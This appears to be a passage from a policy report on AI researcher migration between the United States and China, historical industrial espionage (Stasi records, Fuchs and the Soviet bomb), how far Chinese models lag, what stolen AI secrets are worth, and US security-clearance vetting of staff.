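Measuring returns requires following the same people over time. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked at American institutions. In late 2025, eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. If the 100 are typical of their generation, the true share who went to China is probably between 5 and 18 per cent.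 An older measure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave a similar result. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

A few returnees can matter a great deal. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Yang's move was ordinary migration, although Anthropic has accused Moonshot of copying Claude through millions of queries.

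*The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China. No published study has yet followed a large group into 2026 to measure how fast the number is growing. The 100 researchers were also well established by 2019, and students who arrived later may be more willing to leave.

The United States depends heavily on AI researchers from other countries. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports a CSET estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This group includes many naturalised citizens and some Americans who studied abroad, so the share who are foreign citizens is lower.

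### The researchers behind DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, studied the careers of researchers behind DeepSeek, a successful Chinese developer. They looked up the 223 people named on DeepSeek's first five papers, published between January 2024 and February 2025, in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, and 49 had spent time at an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

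In June 2026, the Hoover Institution published an update by the same researchers that added two papers and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5 per cent, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent had ended up in China. Eighty had an American affiliation at some point, and their work was cited far more often than the other authors' work.

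Zegart and Johnston conclude that American universities train people who then leave. Their sample cannot show how often that happens, because it consists of people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, and most of DeepSeek's staff live in China. A Chinese graduate who stayed at Google could not appear in it. Sheehan and Zhuang, whose sample does not have this problem, found that most people stayed.

OpenAlex also seems to have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The 2025 study lists a children's hospital in Boston and the drug company Otsuka as some authors' current employers. It includes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although according to public accounts he studied and worked in China. Such errors probably inflate the American share. The finding that China can train frontier researchers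 at home would still hold if they were corrected, and might become stronger.

### Thousand Talents and Qiming

The Chinese Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents programme in 2008 to bring back scientists who had settled abroad, and later opened it to foreigners. Full-time recruits typically received a bonus of a million yuan (about $150,000), research money, and help with housing and schools. Others could keep their foreign jobs and spend a few months a year in China. By 2017 the programme had recruited more than 7,000 people, according to a 2019 report by investigators for the US Senate. Some of the contracts the investigators obtained required recruits to transfer rights in their research to a Chinese institution, to recruit others, or to keep the arrangement secret.

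References to Thousand Talents disappeared from Chinese websites in 2018, after American investigators began looking into its members. Reuters reported in August 2023 that a successor called Qiming, which China's industry ministry oversees, was recruiting in sensitive fields such as chips. It offered housing subsidies and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, then about $420,000 to $700,000, and did not publish the names of its recruits. Lohn says China uses both rewards and threats with AI researchers abroad, citing Thousand Talents as the reward and Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make people wanted by Beijing return to China, as the threat.

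Joining a talent programme is not in itself a crime in the United States, and participants usually get into legal trouble for hiding their participation or for what they hand over. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract that promised up to $50,000 a month from Wuhan University of Technology. He told officials who funded his research that he was not involved in Thousand Talents, and he did not declare the income. In 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offences, but prosecutors never accused him of passing on secrets. A judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen.

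An application to a talent programme can also be evidence of economic espionage. Xiaorong You, a chemist, took secret formulas for the coatings inside drink cans from her employers, including Coca-Cola, and planned to use them in a Chinese company. She and her Chinese partner had applied for Thousand Talents funding, which helped prosecutors argue that she meant to benefit the Chinese government. A Tennessee jury convicted her in 2021. Linwei Ding's application to a talent programme, by contrast, came too late to support the espionage charges against him.

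The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars US federal agencies' research staff from foreign talent programmes and requires applicants for federal grants to certify that they do not belong to a "malign" one. That label covers programmes in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea with terms such as unauthorised transfers of research or a ban on leaving. These rules do not cover an engineer at a private AI developer who receives no federal grant, though the employment contract may require disclosure of outside work.

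### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

The most detailed account of covert recruitment in the AI supply chain concerns the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Many of the recruits were Chinese-born and recently retired. One received a signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. In the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

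The machine filled most of a factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The team had also bought second-hand parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates were taking components apart and reassembling them while cameras filmed their desks. The recruits therefore did not build the prototype from memory alone, and nobody can say how much longer the work would have taken without them.

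The account depends on unnamed sources, and no court is known to have examined it. The aliases suggest that the organisers wanted to hide who was working there, but they do not prove that anyone handed over ASML's documents. Retired engineers may usually work where they like. ASML has its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but European privacy law limits how closely it can track former employees, and a Dutch judgment is hard to enforce in China.

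ASML has had more success in court against former employees outside China, although it was slow to call their conduct spying. In 2019 a California court awarded it $845 million against XTAL, an already bankrupt company founded by former employees. When a Dutch newspaper called the case Chinese espionage, ASML rejected the suggestion of a national conspiracy. In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for ASML and the Dutch chip maker NXP to three years in prison for breaching sanctions by sending information on chip production to Russia.

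### Prosecutions in South Korea and Taiwan

A 2006 South Korean law lets the government designate commercial know-how as "national core technologies". Companies must get government approval or notify the government before exporting these technologies. Anyone who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Since July 2025, the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million), and prosecutors have only had to prove that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was the defendant's aim.

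In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory chip technology to CXMT, China's leading maker of such chips. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, a market that Samsung and its Korean competitor SK Hynix dominate. In December prosecutors charged ten more people over newer Samsung technology that they said had also gone to CXMT. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of production steps by hand before leaving for CXMT.

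In 2023, prosecutors charged a former Samsung and SK Hynix executive with stealing plans for a Samsung factory to build a copy about a mile from Samsung's plant in Xi'an, China. He denied the charges. Prosecutors said he had recruited about 200 people from the Korean industry, who would have brought their shared experience in addition to the plans.

Taiwan also requires Chinese companies to get permission before doing business there, which includes hiring. In March 2025 investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of poaching engineers illegally. They alleged that SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, had used a company registered in Samoa to set up an office in Taiwan that appeared to belong to a non-Chinese foreign firm. An engineer who answered the office's advertisement might not have known that the employer was SMIC.

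In 2022 Taiwan's parliament created an offence of economic espionage, which covers taking "national core key technologies" for China or another foreign power and carries 5 to 12 years in prison. A lesser offence covers taking such secrets for use abroad. In August 2025 prosecutors used the law to charge a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. They accused him of getting two TSMC employees to photograph documents about TSMC's most advanced process so that Tokyo Electron could win more business, and asked for 14 years in prison. In December they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tokyo Electron had said it found no evidence that the information reached outsiders. The case shows that such laws can apply to commercial rivalry as well as spying, since the alleged beneficiary was a supplier from a friendly country.

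### China's limits on leaving

China also tries to stop its own researchers from taking knowledge abroad. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. By 2026 the authorities had reportedly stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, for fear that Western companies would poach them. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) links this to a May report about staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek.

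Written rules followed on 15 September 2026. The Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026) reports that China can ban citizens from leaving if they endanger industrial or technological security by violating rules on importing or exporting technology. Citizens who commit a crime abroad that endangers national security can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. China's immigration authority said ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

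How far the rules reach depends on what officials count as exporting technology. If that includes knowledge in an engineer's head, accepting a job in California could qualify. The rules may also discourage the returns that China wants, because a Chinese researcher in the United States who fears being barred from leaving again has a reason not to go home, even for a visit.

Beijing may scrutinise a start-up even after it has moved abroad, as the case of Manus shows. Xiao Hong and his colleagues founded Manus in China, and it became known in March 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out tasks such as research and booking travel. That summer they moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off much of the Chinese staff. In December Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the sale complied with rules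 on technology exports and overseas investment.

In March the Financial Times reported that officials had summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. The government did not publicly confirm the ban. In April China's main economic planning agency blocked the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. By then Manus was legally a Singaporean company, but its founders were Chinese citizens and its engineers had developed the product in China. Chinese founders can no longer assume that moving their headquarters abroad frees them to sell to an American buyer.

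*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li, an analyst at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, who expects students, mid-career engineers and young entrepreneurs to move less because of Chinese travel limits and American visas. Founders and senior researchers may still find a way to move, Li says. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," according to Li. Papers and open-weight models would still cross the border, but without the people who could explain them.

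### American visas

American visa policy has made it harder for some of the same people to enter the United States. Since 2020 the government has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's policy of sharing civilian technology with the military. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

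Most foreign engineers at American companies begin on an H-1B visa, which lets an employer hire a skilled foreigner for several years. In September 2025 the president imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country. In September 2026 the administration proposed a fee of $103,265, according to Stan. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) describes companies offering leading researchers nine-figure pay packages. Such a fee hardly matters to these companies, but it is a much larger burden for start-ups and university laboratories, where many researchers begin.

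The government awards 85,000 H-1B visas a year to ordinary companies. It used to choose among applicants at random, but in December 2025 it adopted a rule that gives better odds to those whose wages are high for their occupation. Kraus points out that this favours seniority over scarce skills, so an experienced event planner could have better odds than a young AI engineer. He cites an estimate that the median salary of successful applicants would rise by only 3 per cent.

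Another proposal would limit foreign students to four years in the United States unless they obtained an extension, although most American doctorates take longer. In a survey that Kraus cites, 18 per cent of foreign students who planned to take a doctorate and stay said they would definitely not have come if such a rule had been in place, and another 31 per cent said they probably would not have. Survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour, and an early fear that foreign enrolment would collapse in 2025 proved exaggerated.

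China is trying to recruit some of the people these policies deter. It introduced a "K visa" for young scientists and engineers in October 2025 and offers large research grants, but judging by the 30 to 1 ratio, it has had little success with Americans so far. Britain has set up a £54 million fund to attract researchers. The 2025 conference data mostly reflect decisions people made years earlier to study or work abroad, so the effect of the newest American rules may not appear until the end of the decade.

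### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to combat economic spying and the theft of trade secrets. It came to include many cases against academics who had not disclosed Chinese positions or funding. MIT Technology Review compiled a database of the programme's cases in December 2021 and found 77, with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but this somewhat understates the prosecutors' success, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, where US authorities could not arrest them.

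Several of the academic cases failed. Anming Hu was acquitted in Tennessee. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after officials confirmed that he had not been required to disclose the information he was accused of hiding. That April, a jury convicted Franklin Tao, a researcher at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three of the convictions, and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

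Many scientists lost their jobs without any criminal case. The journal *Science* reported in 2023 that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had raised concerns with universities about 246 scientists since 2018, most of them Asian, and that 103 had lost their jobs.

The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who headed its national security division, said his review had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of racial bias. But he accepted that the programme's name had helped create a harmful impression that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department would keep bringing such cases under a broader strategy that also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea.

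Between December 2021 and March 2022, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. They published the results in 2023 as *Caught in the Crossfire*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. People who were worried or angry may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may be too high for scientists of Chinese descent as a whole.

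The same researchers used the addresses on published papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States and then left. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent. The number of departures was already growing before 2018 but grew faster afterwards. The pandemic, attacks on Asian Americans and better jobs in China all came in the same years, so the data cannot show how many people left because of the China Initiative. The data also cover all of science, and the AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed through the same period mostly stayed.

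Defenders of the programme answer that the threat was real. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said in 2022 that the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China about every 12 hours. The initiative also covered strong cases, including those of Xiaorong You and Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who pursued GE's engineers. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to revive the initiative under another name, but the Senate did not take up the bill.

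In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, which work on nuclear weapons and now on a large government AI project (The Washington Times, 2026). In recent years as many as 3,200 Chinese citizens had received access to the laboratories, not counting permanent residents. The senators argued that vetting could not reliably identify Communist Party members, and that Beijing could force even honest scientists to reveal what they had learned.

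The concern about coercion is reasonable, especially for people with relatives in China, but banning a whole nationality is a crude response. A ban would not have stopped Lieber, an American, and it would exclude researchers who do not intend to go back. Private AI developers can instead screen foreign staff according to how sensitive their work is. Public hostility towards China can be enough to make staff leave. Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, and said one of his main reasons was a company statement that described China as an adversarial nation.

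## How much the receiving country gains

Governments rarely disclose what their spies have stolen or how useful it was. The best evidence of what a country gains from espionage comes from East Germany, because a database kept by its secret police, the Stasi, survived the fall of communism. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the benefit at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

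### The Stasi's records

Between 1968 and 1989 the Stasi logged 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, most of whom supplied only a handful. Each entry gave the date, the source and some keywords. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, a working paper that preceded the article, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) assigned just over half of the 2,000 most common keywords to one or more of 16 industries. They could then match 151,627 entries to an industry. About two-thirds of those entries concerned computers and electronics. "Military technology" was the second most common keyword but was not assigned to any industry, so the results leave out most of what East Germany's armed forces gained.

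Glitz and Meyersson then calculated each industry's total factor productivity, which is the output that the number of workers and the amount of equipment do not explain:

ln A = ln(Y/L) − 0.33 × ln(K/L)

A is productivity, Y is output, L is the number of workers and K is the value of buildings and machines. The figure 0.33 is a standard assumption about how much capital contributes to output.

Their main equation relates espionage to the change in West Germany's lead over the next three years:

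change in ln(A_W/A_E) = ρ × (S/Y) + η × (P_W − P_E) − θ × ln(A_W/A_E) + λ + π

W and E stand for West and East. S is the number of items the Stasi received about an industry in the previous three years, and Y is that industry's output in East Germany. P is patent applications relative to output, a proxy for research spending. The third term accounts for the tendency of industries that are further behind to catch up faster. λ removes any constant difference in an industry's growth between the two countries, and π removes shocks that hit all East German industries in the same year.

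The working paper's estimate of ρ was −0.049. By that estimate, an industry that received 1.4 more items per million euros of output, a typical variation in the data, narrowed the gap by about 7 percentage points over three years. ITIF (2022), a Washington technology policy institute, gives the published figure as 7.3 points.

### Whether spying caused the gains

East German industries might have caught up with West German ones for reasons other than spying. Planners who wanted to build up an industry could have ordered more spying for it and also given it more money and engineers. A chart reproduced by the American Economic Association shows East German microcomputer production rising along with informants' reports about Intel and Zilog processors. The reports may have helped, but both would also have risen if a ministry had ordered more of each. Spying could also look less useful than it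 was, because when West German companies invented more, informants had more to steal while the gap widened.

Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked for changes in the flow of information that East German planners had not chosen. An engineer at a chemical company could not easily start reporting on computers, so the Stasi redirected its spying mainly by recruiting new people. When Glitz and Meyersson used only informants who were already active in 1970, and the industries they covered that year, they got an estimate of −0.066. A second estimate, based on informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs, was −0.121. Both imply a larger effect than the main estimate, although the differences could be due to chance.

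Both methods have weaknesses. In 1970 the Stasi may already have had most of its informants in industries the government meant to favour. West German counter-intelligence may have driven out informants in the fastest-advancing industries, which would exaggerate the effect of losing them, though Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of this. Patents are also an imperfect measure of research, and the comparison covers only 16 industries.

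If the Stasi's information merely happened to coincide with slow growth in certain West German industries, it should also predict how other countries' industries performed against West Germany's. Glitz and Meyersson tested 18 developed countries and found no such link in 17, which supports the main finding. The exception was Luxembourg, where the link was weak and in the opposite direction.

Spying fairly clearly helped East Germany, but it is much less clear by how much. The 2017 paper estimated that it raised East German productivity by only about 6 per cent. A later draft of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) estimated that the productivity gap with West Germany would have been 9.5 per cent larger without it, and the published estimate is higher still.

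The Stasi's own estimate was far lower than the 7.3 billion West German marks that Glitz and Meyersson calculated in 2017. The longtime head of its science and technology section put the benefit at just over 1.5 billion East German marks a year in the late 1980s. That is only a fifth of Glitz and Meyersson's figure even if the two currencies are treated as equal, and the unofficial rate was 4.4 East German marks to one West German mark. Spies usually have good reason to exaggerate their usefulness. The Stasi may have counted only the direct savings to factories, but the gap is another reason not to rely on the exact 2017 figure.

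The spying cost little compared with any of these estimates of the gain. The foreign intelligence branch had an annual operating budget in the tens of millions of marks, though that excludes what factories spent turning stolen plans into products.

Most of the benefit came from a few items. The Stasi began grading its information in 1980 and rated only 2.8 per cent of the graded items "very valuable". These had by far the largest estimated effect, while the average ones made no measurable difference. Items graded as low value also seemed to help, so the grades or the estimates must be partly unreliable.

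### The effect on East Germany's own research

Industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. The 1.4 extra items per million euros of output were associated with about 0.16 fewer patent applications per million over the next three years, compared with an average of 0.31. The statistical evidence for this is weaker than for the productivity gain. In the working paper's simulation, an East Germany without spies would have done more of its own research, which would have made up for about a quarter of the loss.

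The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from the Stasi's files that its technical espionage ultimately failed, because secrecy conflicted with the openness that science needs and stealing took resources away from inventing. Glitz and Meyersson agree that East German research suffered, but find that the country still gained overall. But their data end in 1989. After reunification, East German companies lost their informants and had to compete with Western companies that had decades more experience doing their own research.

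West German productivity did not measurably suffer. Companies in the two countries mostly sold in separate markets, so better East German products took few customers from West German ones.

### The skills and equipment to use a secret

Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". It depends on engineers who understand the material, machines that can carry out the process, and suppliers who can provide the right inputs. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies do research partly to build this capacity, since people who work on a problem can better understand someone else's solution. A country that cuts its own research because it can steal may therefore gradually become worse at using what it steals.

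The East German data fit this idea. Glitz and Meyersson estimated the effect at −0.388 where East Germany was already close to the West German level. Where it was furthest behind, their estimate was −0.032, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Electronics was among the industries where East Germany was far behind. West Germany's productivity lead there grew from 376 per cent in 1972 to 416 per cent in 1989, even though the Stasi collected more about electronics than about anything else. The working paper estimates that the lead would have reached 562 per cent without espionage. But the simulation assumes that an item of information was equally useful in every industry, so it probably overstates the benefit to electronics.

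In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena, applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 informants delivered a chip and information on how to make it. The company showed its own samples to the country's leaders that year, but East Germany never mass-produced the chip, which Japanese companies were already making in large numbers. Technology stolen by the Soviet Union also often led to dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017). A more recent example is the lithography prototype in Shenzhen, which had yet to make a working chip.

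### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic programme is the best-known case in which espionage saved time. In October 1941 a British official, John Cairncross, passed Moscow a secret report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018) that Moscow did nothing with it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, who became the programme's scientific head, saw the report about a year later and concluded from it that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

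The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He also reported that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which can set off a badly designed bomb too early. Soviet physicists could not discover this themselves because they had no plutonium to test. Under pressure to work fast, they copied the American design for their first bomb, which they tested on 29 August 1949.

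Most estimates of the time saved are between six months and two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had speeded up the work by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years for all the Western spies together. These figures are judgements about a single case, and Dean made his without access to Soviet records. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers said the programme's success had rested on their information, and the scientists replied that it had helped them avoid false trails but left them many problems to solve.

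The Soviet Union could use the stolen atomic secrets because it already had strong physicists. In 1941 two of them had worked out, without help from spies, that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of the right uranium isotope. In 1951 the country tested its own design, which was lighter than its copy of the American bomb and nearly twice as powerful. Soviet scientists also had a lawful source in the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project that the United States published in August 1945.

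But spies could not supply enough uranium, and in August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get it. A search party had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Some estimates credit Fuchs with saving the same amount of time. Problems at the first plutonium reactor later shut it down for a year. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them to find and mine uranium.

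### How far Chinese models are behind

Nobody has published a record of stolen AI secrets comparable to the Stasi's database, but researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, usually by checking when an American model first matched a Chinese model's test scores. Most such estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on a broad index of abilities in the first part of 2026, compared with the three months it had reported in October 2025.

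The gap depends on what the tests cover. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The estimated gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures may understate how far behind the weaker models are. None of these estimates include unreleased models.

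A short gap does not show that China has copied American models. Chinese developers do their own research, read published papers and hire researchers who trained in America. They also have chips, whether bought lawfully, smuggled or rented abroad. Distillation helps too, but we cannot tell from a four-month gap which of these contributed most.

A long gap would not rule out theft either. East Germany fell further behind in electronics even as its spies collected more than ever.

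The gap may also change for reasons unrelated to spying. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who doubts that distillation matters as much as people think, wrote in mid-2026 that he was surprised closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more computing power their developers have. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he suggests that closed developers could gain an advantage by training models directly on feedback from their users. Open-weight developers get less of that feedback because other people run their models.

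To measure the effect of copying, researchers would need to know which company obtained what and when, and compare that company with similar ones that obtained nothing. American developers have some of this information in their records of fraudulent accounts.

### What a stolen lead is worth

Suppose a secret training method puts an American developer six months ahead of a Chinese rival, whose own researchers would discover the method in four months. If a spy steals it on the first day, the rival gains at most four months, because it would have had the method by then anyway. If the spy steals it at the end of the third month, the rival gains at most one month, and if the spy steals it after the fourth month, the rival gains nothing.

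More generally,

gain ≤ min(L, R − t) − d

L is the lead that the secret gives, R is the time until the rival would discover it independently, t is the time of the theft, and d is any extra time the rival needs to make the stolen method work on its own machines. If the result is negative, the gain is zero. For example, if L is six months, R is four months, the theft happens after one month and adaptation takes six weeks, the rival gains at most a month and a half.

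The time saved by stealing several secrets depends on whether the developer would have found them at the same time or one after another. If ten teams would each have found one method within four months, stealing all ten methods saves at most four months, although it also frees the teams for other work. If one team would have had to find them in sequence, the savings could add up. R can also change, because a developer that expects to receive stolen methods may stop looking for its own, as East German industries seem to have done. Each theft then appears to save more time because the developer has become slower at finding methods itself.

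Even a few months could matter a great deal if the method speeds up AI research, because the rival would then also make its next discoveries sooner.

### From East Germany and the bomb to AI

Absorptive capacity matters as much in AI as it did in East Germany. Chinese developers, who already train strong models, have plenty of it and could probably put a stolen method to use quickly. But the same skills would help them discover the method themselves, which shortens R and makes the theft less valuable. The East German figures suggest that the most capable receivers gain most, but East German industries had few other ways to learn what Western companies knew. No study has measured which effect is stronger in AI.

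Physical resources also limit the gain. A Chinese developer with a stolen training method still needs chips, just as the Soviet Union needed uranium for its bomb. A few secrets will probably account for most of the value, so the number of files or pages stolen is a poor guide to the damage. A secret that fits in one sentence could be worth more than the thousand files Linwei Ding took from Google.

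The 15 per cent estimate should not be applied to China. East Germany had a planned economy under a Western trade embargo, while Chinese developers can lawfully read foreign research, hire abroad and download models. Glitz and Meyersson think that strongly centralised states such as China may turn stolen information into productivity much as East Germany did. This is more plausible for a state laboratory than for DeepSeek or Moonshot, because the two companies compete and an intelligence service would have to choose which to help. A company that cut its own research to wait for stolen secrets could also lose customers to a Chinese rival, so domestic research is less likely to fall than it was in East Germany.

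West Germany's lack of measurable losses is no comfort to American developers either, because they compete with Chinese ones for customers around the world.

The historical cases are least useful for estimating the gain from stolen model weights. Fuchs's description of the bomb still left the Soviet Union years of work on reactors and plutonium, but someone with the weights and enough chips could have the model running within days. The thief would gain roughly the time it would otherwise take to get an equally good model. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, stealing the best publicly available American model on its release day would advance China's hacking abilities by about that long. Stealing a stronger, unreleased model would gain more time.

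## Vetting and security clearances for AI staff

The few employees who can copy an unreleased model are obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service that wants it. Governments try to keep spies out of jobs with access to secrets by investigating people before hiring them or granting that access. In the United States, a person who passes receives a security clearance, but most employees of frontier AI developers cannot obtain one under current rules because they do not work with classified information.

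### How a clearance works

Individuals cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a particular job, as USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for contractors, notes. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about former homes and employers, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with official and commercial records. For a Top Secret clearance, they usually also interview the applicant and people such as neighbours and former colleagues.

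An adjudicator then weighs the findings against the 13 guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which officials usually call SEAD-4. The Director of National Intelligence issued the document as Security Executive Agent. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

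The foreign influence guideline is the one most likely to affect AI researchers. It covers relatives, friends, business partners and property abroad if they expose the applicant to pressure or divided loyalty. Adjudicators consider the country involved, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets, so a mother in Shanghai raises more concern than one in Toronto. Deep ties to the United States count in the applicant's favour, as does promptly reporting suspicious approaches.

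Foreign preference means acting as though another country's interests came first. Holding a second citizenship does not disqualify anyone, but hiding a foreign passport may. Adjudicators also review finances, looking for debts that might tempt someone to sell secrets and for wealth that the person's known income cannot explain.

Adjudicators are supposed to consider the whole person, so favourable evidence under one guideline can outweigh unfavourable evidence under another. But they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, unlike a criminal court, which resolves reasonable doubt in favour of the defendant. The process also relies on applicants to be truthful about their lives, and deliberate lies are grounds for refusal if investigators discover them.

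The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85 per cent of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). In mid-2026 contractors' employees waited an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to the recruitment site ClearanceJobs: 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudicator's decision. Secret clearances took an average of 197 days. These averages cover every case, whereas DCSA used to report only the fastest 90 per cent, so they do not show that the process has become slower. Older figures are also a poor guide because GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found "significant data reliability issues".

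About 80 per cent of the people agencies vet start work before their vetting is complete, after a preliminary decision based on partial checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA is using AI to make what one official called "little tiny decisions" and pass the results to a human.

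The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to changes. DCSA stopped offering nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting. In the quarter to June, the backlog of alerts that needed an investigator grew from 9,000 to 27,000. ClearanceJobs reports that employers have no reliable deadline for resolving an alert, and that some of the people flagged are still working in trusted positions.

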